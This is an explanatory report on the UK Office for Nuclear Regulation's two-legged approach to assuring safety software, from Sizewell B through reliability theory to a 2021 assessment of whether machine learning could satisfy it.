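# The UK nuclear regulator's two-legged approach to software assurance and its application to machine learning

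## From Sizewell B to the present rules: what the two legs require

The two-legged approach is how Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects operators to justify software on which safety depends. An operator has to show that the supplier produced the software to a high standard from start to finish, and has to have people independent of that supplier examine the finished product thoroughly. ONR's predecessor developed the method in the early 1990s for the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk. It now applies across Britain's nuclear sites, and since 2021 researchers working for ONR have asked whether machine learning could satisfy it.

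### Why software needs a method of its own

Engineers usually estimate the reliability of a pump or a relay from records of how often similar ones have failed. Such parts wear out or break more or less at random, so the records are a fair guide to the future, and a second identical part protects against the failure of the first. Neither method carries over to software, because a program fails only through faults in its design, as Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) explained in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*. A design fault can remain in the code without causing harm until a particular input triggers it. Every copy of the program contains the same fault, so four identical computers that receive the same readings can all fail at once.

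Testing is also weaker evidence for software than elsewhere in engineering. A bridge that bears ten tonnes will normally bear five. Software has no such ordering of hard and easy cases, so success on one input does not guarantee success on a neighbouring one, and there are far too many inputs to test them all. Repairs are risky too, because fixing a bug means changing the design. Littlewood and colleagues cite a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but brought down long-distance service on the Eastern seaboard for several hours. Their working assumption was that any program of reasonable size contains bugs.

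They did not oppose computers in reactors. By 1991 the protection computers in Canada's CANDU reactors had run for 288 computer-years and all their failures had been safe, whereas about one in four failures in the conventional parts of the same systems was potentially unsafe. Nuclear computers had mostly performed well once installed. The difficulty was proving beforehand that they would, which their owners had struggled to do.

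In Britain that burden of proof falls on the operator. According to the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, ONR grants the site licences and the companies that hold them bear primary responsibility for safety. The responsible organisation, which ONR calls the dutyholder, writes a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. ONR's inspectors judge the safety case against the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). The SAPs are not law, and a dutyholder may depart from them if it can justify doing so. One principle, ESS.27, deals with software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), known as TAG 46, explains to inspectors how to apply it.

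### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). Its main function is to shut the reactor down when plant conditions reach a safety limit. A secondary system of hard-wired circuits, which runs no software, backs it up.

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the regulator at the time, needed a way to assess software-based protection. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the "special case procedure" that the NII developed for this purpose. According to a later summary by Littlewood and colleagues, the procedure applies to any item of plant whose technology rules out the traditional proof of integrity. The licensee must then construct another argument, usually a "multi-legged" one, and the NII decides whether it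 is acceptable.

According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in October 1991 that the NII wanted a robust demonstration of excellence of production, independent design assessment, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. The present scheme is similar, except that testing now counts towards both legs instead of being a separate element.

Meeting those demands was an enormous job. Ulbrich (2024), in *Fallstudie*, a set of university lecture slides that draws on technical papers from the time, puts the software at about 100,000 lines of code and describes five lines of checking:

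- The engineering company NNC reviewed the development documents, the source code and its data.
- Nuclear Electric, the company building the reactor, checked that the design carried out the system's requirements.
- TA Consultancy Services analysed the source code, procedure by procedure, with MALPAS, a tool from a Ministry of Defence laboratory that can compare what code does with a mathematical statement of what it should do.
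- Nuclear Electric compared the source code with the machine code installed in the computers, because a faulty compiler can spoil a correct program.
- Rolls-Royce and Associates ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests.

Ulbrich estimates the effort at 250 person-years, and Westinghouse, the supplier, had already spent roughly as much. The MALPAS analysts sent Nuclear Electric about 2,000 comments, none of which concerned a possible malfunction of the protection system. About 40 per cent called for changes to the requirements or specifications, 8 per cent called for non-critical changes to the code, and the rest called for no change. The comparison of source and machine code revealed 11 discrepancies, one of them a serious defect in the compiler. This last finding is less well supported than the others because, by Ulbrich's account, it was leaked and never officially published. If it is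 correct, it is the best single argument for examining the finished product, because no amount of care in writing the source code would have exposed a fault in the compiler.

In 1992 the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety worried that software this complex would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system did not cover every fault. The British Computer Society then wrote an open letter to the NII. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society called dependence on every item in a 100,000-line program "unsatisfactory" and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. In March 1993 a minister told Parliament that, in the NII's view, the society had raised no new safety issue (Hansard, 1993). The two sides still had some common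 ground, because the NII had itself asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure.

### From a special case to a standing rule

In March 1995 the same advisory committee set up a study group on the safety of operational computer systems. Littlewood chaired the group, which finished in October 1997, and the account of software failure above comes from its final report. Hunns sat with the group as the regulator's observer and Wainwright was its technical secretary, so people with experience of Sizewell B were involved throughout.

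An appendix to the report lists seven things the NII would look for in a computer-based safety system. Six concern how the licensee and its suppliers specify, build, test and modify the system, and the seventh is a comprehensive independent assessment of the final product. The appendix acknowledges that this is a "heavy burden", but explains that nobody could yet predict by analysis that a software-based design would meet a numerical reliability target, so the NII had to rely mainly on qualitative evidence.

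By the time of ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an earlier edition of TAG 46, the list had become two named legs, with the Sizewell B papers by Hunns and Wainwright as precedents. In that edition, ONR asked that the independent examination find "no significant number of errors". In the current edition, it asks that the examination reveal no significant faults or errors "that compromise the system's required safety performance", which shifts the emphasis from the number of errors to their possible effects. The 2,000 comments at Sizewell B suggest why a count alone is a poor measure.

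The text of ESS.27 has also changed. The older version named both legs, but the 2014 version is a single sentence stating that, where reliability depends significantly on software, "compliance with appropriate standards and practices throughout the software development lifecycle" should provide assurance of the final design. Both legs now appear in the explanatory paragraphs underneath, which TAG 46 builds on. Issue 7 of the guide, from December 2023, made no technical changes to the previous issue.

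### Production excellence

ONR defines production excellence (PE) as a demonstration of excellence in every aspect of production, from the initial specification to the final commissioned system. Its three elements require developers to thoroughly apply design practice that matches current standards for safety software, work under a modern quality management system, and carry out a testing programme that checks every function of the system.

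The standards come mostly from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They are not mandatory, but a dutyholder has to justify each departure and would find it hard to make a case without them. They all rest on the principle that developers should avoid errors, find and remove those they fail to avoid, and design the system to tolerate those they fail to find. Developers need an unambiguous, comprehensive and verified specification from the earliest stages, because every later check is made against it.

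Testing continues throughout production. Before installation, people who took no part in specification or design check that each phase meets the requirements set by the previous one (verification) and that the complete system meets its specification (validation). Once the system is on site, a different group devises a demonstration that it works together with the plant. For a reactor safety system of the highest class, ONR gives twelve months as an example of how long the full system should run on site before active commissioning.

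Under the detailed coding advice, developers should avoid recursion (routines that call themselves) and should not let a program claim memory as it runs. Both techniques are common in commercial software, but they obstruct static analysis, the examination of code without running it. ONR wants developers to keep in mind, as they write, that others must be able to check the software.

### Independent confidence building measures

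The second leg consists of independent confidence building measures (ICBMs). In these, a team independent of the suppliers should thoroughly assess whether the system is fit for its purpose. The team should preferably use different methods from the suppliers, because two teams with the same tool and habits are likely to miss the same things.

ONR lists three parts to the ICBMs. Assessors make a "searching analysis" of the final system, using static analysis among other techniques. They check the design and production processes, including whether the specification was adequate and whether the developers interpreted it correctly. They also assess the whole testing programme, tracing tests back to the specification to confirm that the system meets it. The ICBMs therefore cover more than the product, since in the last two parts people other than the producers review what the producers did.

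Static analysis has the most demanding practical requirement, access to the source code. ONR expects reasonable efforts to obtain the code for systems of every safety class, and a justification where those efforts fail. Access is a particular problem for smart devices, which are bought-in instruments that contain software.

The assessors also have to show that a technique is adequate before they apply it, and a new or unproven technique needs an especially full demonstration. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins was to use MALPAS on the reactor protection software for Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. Although MALPAS had already been used at Sizewell B, Atkins would start with a trial analysis to demonstrate the tool and settle the methods. The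 check has to be complete before any fuel is loaded into the reactors.

In 2008 ONR was quite specific about independence, saying that assessors outside the licensee's purchasing group should have financial autonomy and a reporting route to the main board. The 2023 text is more general and describes levels of independence that rise with the importance of the system. For the highest class, it adds a review in which qualified people who did not carry out the ICBMs judge whether the chosen combination was adequate.

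### How the legs depend on each other

Several rules keep the two legs independent. ICBMs apply to the delivered product, after the manufacturer has finished its verification and validation. If the assessors worked on drafts, they would in effect join the development team, and their findings would no longer be evidence of what the team produces without them. A dutyholder may argue for an earlier start, but only on code that has already passed the manufacturer's own independent verification.

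Weaknesses in production call for compensating activities, which are extra work aimed at the specific weakness, such as running more tests in an area where the supplier ran too few. This work counts towards the PE leg, not as an ICBM. A dutyholder may use the same kind of technique as both a compensating activity and an ICBM only if the two uses differ enough, for example if two static analyses use different tools. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a modern Chinese reactor design, the company seeking approval had found significant shortfalls in a computer platform's PE against the expectations for the highest safety class, and had drawn up a programme of work to address them.

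If the ICBMs reveal a significant number of faults, ONR requires the dutyholder to do more than correct them, because whatever let those faults through the production process probably let others through too. The dutyholder must thoroughly re-examine that process, establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the ICBMs to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements. ONR sets no figure for "significant", so an inspector has to judge.

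Statistical testing may count towards either leg. If the manufacturer does it as part of PE, inspectors should not expect it to be repeated, but an independent assessor must still review its adequacy. ONR may ask less of one leg if the other is stronger, but "both legs need to be sound". However strong one leg is, the dutyholder still needs software of known origin and an independent assessment of it.

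### Grading, and the system without a computer

ONR grades its expectations, because applying all of them to a minor instrument would be disproportionate. Safety functions fall into categories A to C by importance, and the systems that perform them fall into classes 1 to 3. Each class corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL) on the four-level scale in IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. The SIL indicates how rigorous the techniques should be.

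| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function category | A | B | C |
| Initial expectation for techniques | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| Who verifies and validates | A separate department, ideally under different line management | Competent people who did not do the work in question | As for class 2 |
| Static analysis | As for class 2, plus boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors | Design review plus control-flow and data-flow analysis | A design review may be enough |
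| What off-site tests must exercise | Every line, branch and path | Every line and branch | Every line |

Even at class 1, ONR limits the reliability that can be claimed for any single computer-based system. This reliability is expressed as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a safety system fails when called on to act. A plant that needs more protection than the limit allows must have a second system.

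Sizewell B's reactor protection as a whole had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. According to ONR, this was typically split into 10⁻³ for the computer-based primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. (Ulbrich's slides give 10⁻⁴ as the requirement for the primary system, but the regulator's account deserves more weight.) Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. If both contain programs written with the same misunderstanding of a requirement, the second may fail on nearly every demand where the first fails, which would make the true figure closer to 10⁻³ than to 10⁻⁷. The justification at Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

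Littlewood and colleagues accepted that having two teams write different programs brings some benefit, but experiments had shown much less than if the programs failed independently. They called claims of extreme reliability that rest on complete independence "not believable". A quarter of a century later, ONR still regards the question as open. It therefore expects that where a category A function has diverse safety systems and one uses a computer, another should not, and inspectors may ask the same for category B. A dutyholder that wants two diverse computer-based systems can still argue for them case by case, under a procedure ONR still calls a "special case". Each system must then satisfy ESS.27 on its own, and an independent assessment must cover everything that could make both fail together.

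Recent designs have mostly taken the simpler route. The UK HPR1000 uses a hardware-based platform for its secondary protection. In the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, which ONR has also been assessing, the hard-wired diverse protection system is class 1 and the main reactor protection system is only class 2.

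## How much confidence two legs can give: theory and practice since 2003

ONR limits any single computer-based safety system to a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in ten thousand demands. It expects an ESS.27 case for any claim better than about 3 × 10⁻¹, roughly one failure in three demands. It chose this threshold so that claims of around one in ten would fall clearly inside the rule. The limit also depends on the class of the system. The claim for a class 3 system is normally 10⁻¹ and can reach 10⁻² with a stronger case, while the claim for a class 2 system is normally 10⁻² and can reach 10⁻³. Inspectors also watch for dutyholders who add up small claims for several weak systems to get one large reduction in risk.

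ONR accepts that better software engineering could one day justify a figure below 10⁻⁴. According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a retrospective from the London safety consultancy Adelard, the present limit came from the practicalities of testing and made no allowance for doubt about the assumptions behind the evidence. Most of the theory since 2003 addresses that doubt.

### What 46,000 tests can show

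In statistical testing, testers draw demands at random, in the proportions in which the plant would produce them, and record whether the system fails. If the true pfd is p, the system has a chance of 1 − p of handling one demand correctly and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n independent demands in a row. To claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence, testers need a run so long that a system exactly that bad would survive it only one time in a hundred:

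(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.01

n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050

ONR says that supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests with no failures. A claim ten times stronger needs about ten times as many tests, so 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 and 10⁻⁵ about 460,000. Lower confidence requires fewer tests. At 50 per cent, the level engineers use for best estimates in a plant-wide risk analysis, 10⁻⁴ takes only about 7,000. The 55,000 random tests at Sizewell B would have been enough for 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent if the system passed them all and the demands were realistic.

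The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, so testers have to return the system to the same state before each one. The test demands must match those of the real plant in kind and frequency. The oracle, which decides if a test has succeeded, must detect every failure, and ONR warns that building one can be a challenge. The system must also have the same configuration as in the plant and stay unchanged, because the results apply only to the version tested. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines independence with a model in which test outcomes can depend on each other. Wrongly assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic, but does not always do so.

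ONR therefore uses test statistics to support a case that rests mainly on examining the design, the code and the process that produced them.

### What a second argument adds

More tests of the same kind cannot remove a doubt about the test conditions, but a different kind of argument might. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each leg of a safety argument has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, and that the safety claim is unsupported only if both legs are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If a flaw in one leg makes a flaw in the other 50 per cent likely, the chance is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. That is half the chance of a flaw in a single leg, but ten times the chance of two independent flaws.

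Regulators had been accepting multi-legged arguments for more than a decade, with no formal theory of what a second leg was worth, when Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, took up the question. In a later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), they treat a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. Let α be the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and p the chance that they are false. If the claim fails whenever the assumptions do, which is the cautious view, the total doubt is at most

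α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are each 1 per cent, the doubt is about 2 per cent, twice the figure from the test result alone. Further tests reduce α but not p, so beyond a certain point they are hardly worth running.

Bloomfield and Littlewood then set both α and p at 10 per cent, which gives 81 per cent confidence from one statistical leg. They added a second leg of the same strength and assumed that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, so the second could only protect against false assumptions in the first. Its benefit depends on how likely it is that both sets of assumptions are false.

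| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

A different kind of second leg, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, gave more confidence. Assuming a 10 per cent chance that the specification itself is wrong, the proof alone gives 90 per cent confidence. Combining it with the same testing leg gives 98.1 per cent if the two legs' assumptions fail independently.

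Bloomfield and Littlewood did not believe in that independence. If the test demands are unrealistic, the engineers have misunderstood something about the plant, and the specification they wrote for the proof becomes more doubtful too. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. Physicists had overstated the accuracy of their results for more than a century, despite peer review and rivalry between laboratories, and software assessors can hardly expect to do better. Assessors might be able to choose assumptions that rarely fail together, but weaker assumptions would probably need more evidence to support the same claim.

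These examples do not quite match ONR's two legs. A large part of production excellence (PE) is evidence about how people worked, and it takes expert judgement to convert evidence of a good process into a probability of failure. The formulas are more useful for identifying sources of doubt than for calculating how much doubt remains in a particular safety case.

### When good news lowers confidence

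*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) modelled the dependence between a testing leg and a proof leg in more detail. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities with probabilities, to represent an expert's beliefs about a system with a claimed pfd better than 10⁻³. The testing leg relies on the oracle and the proof leg relies on the specification. An expert who learns that one of these is wrong will usually trust the other less.

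Littlewood and Wright kept the model simple by assuming that test demands are perfectly realistic, that a faulty oracle misses every failure, and that any program will pass verification against a wrong specification. They studied only the best outcome, in which the system passes every test and verification succeeds.

Two legs usually helped. In one example, each leg alone left about 12 per cent doubt and the two together left 4.5 per cent, though multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4 per cent. In another example, the specification had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. With the same tests and proof, the final doubt was 0.022 per cent if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, but 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle was always wrong in those cases.

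They also found cases in which a second successful leg reduced confidence in the claim. One imaginary expert starts with 80 per cent confidence. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96 per cent. With both, the expert's confidence is 96.7 per cent, so adding the verification to the tests increases the expert's doubt nearly ninetyfold.

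This expert's prior beliefs explain the result. The expert gave the program only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, even with a correct specification, and an imperfect program would almost certainly fail verification. But any program would pass if the specification were wrong. Under these parameters, a pass is therefore more than a hundred times more likely with a wrong specification than with a right one. After a pass, the expert starts to doubt the specification, then the oracle, and then the clean test results.

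Littlewood and Wright found these numbers by computer search and thought some of them were unlikely to match anyone's real beliefs. Their cautious assumptions may also exaggerate the effect. They took no position on whether it occurs in practice. They found no example of the reverse, in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. Still, the reasoning is recognisable, because software sometimes passes a test that was not checking anything.

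### The chance that the accepted claim is wrong

Some doubt remains after any assessment, however many legs it has. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, ask what that doubt implies for the next demand on a newly approved system. Suppose that assessors have confidence P that the pfd is no worse than a claimed low value L, and are certain that it is no worse than some higher value H. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

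P × L + (1 − P) × H

With 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁹ and a worst case of 10⁻³, the result is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the claim is wrong, so proving a lower L would make no practical difference.

ONR's limits are much less ambitious, but the same formula applies. Suppose, for illustration, that there is 99 per cent confidence in 10⁻⁴ and the worst case is 10⁻¹. The bound is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If other evidence firmly rules out anything worse than 10⁻², the bound falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) makes a general case for such fall-back arguments, because evidence for even a modest level of safety improves what operators can claim early in a system's life. A second leg therefore need not support the full claim if it can show that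 the system would still be tolerable if the main argument failed.

Safe operation also raises confidence, though slowly. In the 2024 paper, an assessor who starts 80 per cent sure of a pfd of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 demands without an accident before accepting even 10⁻⁴ as an upper bound. A reactor's shutdown system is unlikely to receive that many real demands in its lifetime.

The weak point is where P and H come from. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Strigini (2025) stresses in the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive, intensive analyses can be wrong even without human wickedness or regulatory capture. Researchers have not settled how to do the calculation for a whole safety case, and Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a new method as recently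 as December 2025 in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

### How far different methods prevent shared errors

ONR deals with shared errors by having independent assessors use different methods and tools from the supplier's, rather than by asking dutyholders to calculate the dependence between the legs. If a technique carries a lot of uncertainty, the dutyholder should consider adding a different one. These measures reduce the chance that a coding fault will be missed in both legs for the same reason.

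The two-legged approach gives less protection against a wrong specification. The supplier tests the system against the specification, the independent assessors trace those tests back to it, and a mathematical proof also starts from it. In Littlewood and Wright's model, this shared dependence is how a single mistake undermines both legs. ONR rightly tells the assessors to check whether the specification is adequate. That takes people who understand the plant, and a second code analyser cannot replace them. Experience at Sizewell B suggests that the effort is worthwhile, since about 40 per cent of the comments from the code analysis there called for changes to requirements or specifications.

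ONR does not multiply the confidence from one leg by the confidence from the other, and even two very strong legs cannot justify claiming a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for a single system.

### Smart devices

Smart devices test the method in practice because buyers start with so little information about them. Manufacturers develop most of these instruments for general industry and sell them as sealed products that users can configure but not reprogram. The source code is valuable, and nuclear companies buy too few devices to have much bargaining power to obtain it. Analogue replacements have become hard to find, so the devices are difficult to avoid.

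For these devices, ONR accepts a PE assessment against IEC 61508 instead of the nuclear standards. It also gives an example of how the independent confidence building measures (ICBMs) might increase with class. At class 3, they could consist of device tests, maintenance records, evidence of prior use and an analysis of how the hardware can fail. Class 2 adds static and dynamic analysis of the source code, and class 1 adds statistical testing and a review of the development tools. If the manufacturer of a class 2 device refuses to release its code despite all reasonable attempts to obtain it, statistical testing may be an appropriate substitute. ONR stresses that no general selection of ICBMs has been agreed, so dutyholders have to justify their own.

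*Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, by Guerra, Butler and George, describes how Adelard tried the approach on a device for the highest safety class. Hitachi-GE was seeking approval for a boiling water reactor design and had to convince ONR that its method of justifying smart devices was workable. The device was a Moore Industries temperature transmitter, which reads a sensor and sends out a matching electrical signal. The assessors excluded its digital communication function because the manufacturer advises against using it while the device performs a safety function.

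For the PE leg, the manufacturer completed Emphasis, a questionnaire of around 400 questions that British nuclear licensees had drawn up from IEC 61508. The assessors set it to SIL 3, which in their scheme requires a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. Once the parties had agreed access to confidential material, the manufacturer spent a few weeks preparing its answers and evidence. The assessors then visited for three days to go through them with the developers. They found a limited number of gaps and considered all of them feasible to address. In Hitachi-GE's method, the remedy depends on the gap. For example, a manufacturer without formal control of software versions has to introduce it, while the licensee can make up for missing design documents by working backwards from the source code, if it can get the code.

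For the ICBM leg, the assessors used a property-based approach, which means choosing techniques to check the behaviour a device must have. They also searched the code for typical weaknesses. They organised the work using claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), a notation that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it. The four claims were that the transmitter does everything required of it, does nothing unexpected, contains no typical code defects, and copes with adverse conditions.

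The checks needed the source code as well as the device, and the assessors chose tools that the manufacturer had not used:

- They wrote a mathematical specification for one fairly complex function in the main code and proved that the code met it.
- They looked for run-time errors, for interrupts that could corrupt shared data, and for sequences of calls that could exhaust the memory reserved for them.
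- They checked that secondary functions, such as configuration, could not interfere with the temperature measurement.
- They tested the accuracy of the calculations in simulation, and tested the device itself with broken wires, power interruptions and inputs far outside its normal range.

The proof revealed nothing that required a change to the code, and Guerra and colleagues reported no technical "showstoppers". They concluded that the approach was feasible, but not that the transmitter was fit for a class 1 function. They had taken each technique only far enough to show that it would work. Their list of techniques did not include statistical testing, so the study gives no measured pfd to compare with the SIL 3 figure.

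The supplier's cooperation mattered more than any of the tools. Guerra and colleagues wrote that the assessment would have been impossible without it, and they expected more difficulty with suppliers less familiar with nuclear work. Both legs also relied on the supplier's documents and code. The assessors judged the device's accuracy and response time against its own specification, so a device whose specification did not suit the reactor could have passed. Hitachi-GE's full method has separate steps for defining what the application needs and showing that the device is suitable, but the pilot study did not cover those steps.

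## 2021: Adelard tests the approach against machine learning

In *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report that ONR commissioned, Adelard examined whether the two legs could apply to machine learning. In machine learning, developers supply many examples instead of writing the rules a program follows. A training program then adjusts numbers called weights inside a model until the model's outputs match the examples closely enough. Adelard mainly considered pre-trained systems, whose weights stay fixed in use.

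Adelard did a desk analysis of the SAPs and ONR's technical guides, using its knowledge of machine learning, and did not test the two legs on a real system. It found the principles strong, but thought the guidance under them needed interpretation and a stated rationale before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning. Part of the difficulty applies to any software, because TAG 46 does not settle what each leg has to prove.

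### What each leg has to prove

ONR's definition of production excellence (PE) covers "all aspects of production", which could mean an excellent process, an excellent product or both. Adelard found support for each reading in TAG 46. It also noted, while admitting the point was pedantic, that the definition requires a comprehensive testing programme but does not say that the system must pass. The requirement for independent confidence building measures (ICBMs) is just as unclear. The SAPs call for a "thorough assessment" of fitness for purpose, but one description in TAG 46 suggests only gaining confidence by applying some independent techniques.

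Adelard set out three possible readings. The last column of the table draws out a consequence of each that Adelard did not spell out.

| Reading | What PE shows | What the ICBMs show | If assessors cannot complete an ICBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full assessments | The software is fit for purpose | The software is fit for purpose, by a different route | PE still supports the whole claim, with less confidence |
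| One full assessment and one targeted | The software is fit for purpose | The suspected weak points are sound | A specific doubt remains open |
| Process, then product | The process and the artefacts it produced are excellent | The software is fit for purpose | No complete argument for fitness remains |

A check can also fail by finding a serious fault. If PE was a full assessment of fitness, that assessment reached the wrong conclusion, and the dutyholder has to find out what else it got wrong. If the ICBMs were targeted, the fault may only confirm a weakness the assessors already suspected, while clean results would give little evidence about the parts they didn't check. If PE covered only process and artefacts, the supplier may have followed good practice and still produced an unfit system, which calls the good practice itself into question.

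The readings also differ on what the assessors should know beforehand. Two full assessments benefit from being designed separately, whereas a targeted one depends on knowing what PE found. Adelard thought it might be better to choose the ICBMs with that knowledge. In the current TAG 46, ONR tells dutyholders to decide the strategy and plan for the ICBMs at the start of a project, which is hard to reconcile with targeting them based on PE's findings.

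Adelard slipped on the boundary itself. Its list of relevant clauses puts independent assessment of the testing programme under PE, although the SAPs place it in the second leg, as does Adelard's own description of the legs shortly afterwards. The difference matters because a supplier could otherwise treat a review of its own tests as part of production, leaving the ICBMs without one of their three parts. (The clauses are those of the 2014 SAPs. A successor, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), has gone out for consultation.)

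### Applying the clauses to a trained model

PE depends on accepted standards, and in 2021 those for machine learning were new or unfinished. In its report for ONR, Adelard singled out ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving, which excludes sensors based on machine learning and requires only about five tests. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is much more comprehensive, but Adelard's first impression was that it dealt with development mainly by citing existing standards such as IEC 61508.

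AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows what a production standard for machine learning might contain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a six-stage process that runs alongside development. Developers define the model's safety role, turn the system's safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they add a part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

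In the York example, a car has to recognise stop signs. One safety requirement is that the detector correctly finds any stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames. The developers convert this and two related requirements into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, and require the model to reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. They record why they chose each data set and model. An inspector could audit all of this, so AMLAS would give "excellence" some definite meaning. But it leaves developers to justify that their thresholds and data are sufficient, and it provides no way to derive a pfd from the quality of the process.

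The ICBMs call for "complete" checking of the finished software. As with conventional software, nobody can test every input or assume that software that passes on one input will pass on similar ones. Testing every input is even harder with images, since a single high-definition colour image contains more than six million values. Measuring code coverage doesn't help much either, because many neural networks run nearly the same instructions for every image. A few tests could therefore exercise almost every line of code while revealing little about the weights.

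Developers can instead aim for complete coverage of the conditions they have thought of. The original York manual, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), gives an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check can find the ones with no images. According to the manual, most practical systems will have gaps, and developers should explain why these are tolerable. This is a workable meaning of "complete", but a weaker one than ONR's wording suggests, because it doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed.

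For the "searching analysis of the final system", Adelard suggested static analysis, simulation and model checking, which automatically searches for violations of a stated property. Static analysis works well on the ordinary software around a model, where errors can be dangerous. Adelard cites a robot in which an invalid number could have caused uncontrolled acceleration. The model's weights are harder to analyse. Mathematical tools can prove that small changes to a particular input will not alter a model's answer, but Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these tools could not yet handle the large networks that many industrial applications use.

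Checking the specification raises a different problem. People often choose machine learning because they cannot fully describe what they want, such as every way a pedestrian can appear in a photograph. The training examples and their labels then make up much of the specification, and Adelard asked how anyone would check that. Small labelling decisions can have large effects. The York manual cites a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the specialists who labelled the images settled disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote. Independent assessors would therefore need to inspect the labelling rules and relabel a sample themselves. Adelard found that the SAPs had no detailed guidance on managing such data.

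Statistical testing transfers better, because it needs no explanation of how a system reaches its answers. But the performance Adelard found in 2021 was poor by nuclear standards. Even the best object detectors rarely found more than 90 per cent of the objects in single images, and missing one in ten corresponds to a pfd of about 10⁻¹. Adelard calculated that a majority vote among five such sensors would be right 99.1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent.

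Adelard's own figures give reason to doubt that repeated looks help that much. One tracking system missed about 24 per cent of objects in individual video frames, and lost about 22 per cent of objects for more than four-fifths of their time in view. If the misses had been independent from frame to frame, the system would have lost hardly any objects for that long, but a model that fails to recognise something once will often fail again a moment later.

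### Why the techniques should work

When ONR accepts a technique for conventional software, it can draw on decades of practice. Adelard wanted to know what each technique contributes so that it could look for an equivalent in machine learning, but it found no stated theory that explained this. For example, static analysis may show that a program contains no run-time errors, but concluding that its pfd is 10⁻³ takes a further argument, which the standards do not supply. The people who wrote the standards presumably relied on experience with earlier systems, but they did not record their rationale or test it explicitly.

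A technique can also be good policy on average without improving any given system. Adelard's example is diverse software, which tends to raise reliability across a population of systems, but its effect has to be evaluated separately for each one.

The criticism is sound, but it matters less for conventional software than for machine learning. ONR does not claim to derive a pfd from a list of techniques, and experience can support its judgement where the technology is familiar. For machine learning, assessors lack both the theory and a comparable track record.

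Adelard's report for ONR proposes four next steps:

- Model the different readings of the two legs, varying factors such as the types of error and the effectiveness of the checks, to see when each gives better regulatory outcomes.
- Consider organising assurance around properties instead of techniques, and identify what nobody yet knows about how well the techniques work.
- Work out how regulation should treat uncertainty and confidence, including for systems that do not behave deterministically.
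- Develop principles for when assessors need access to a system's internal details, and for what can make up for a lack of access.

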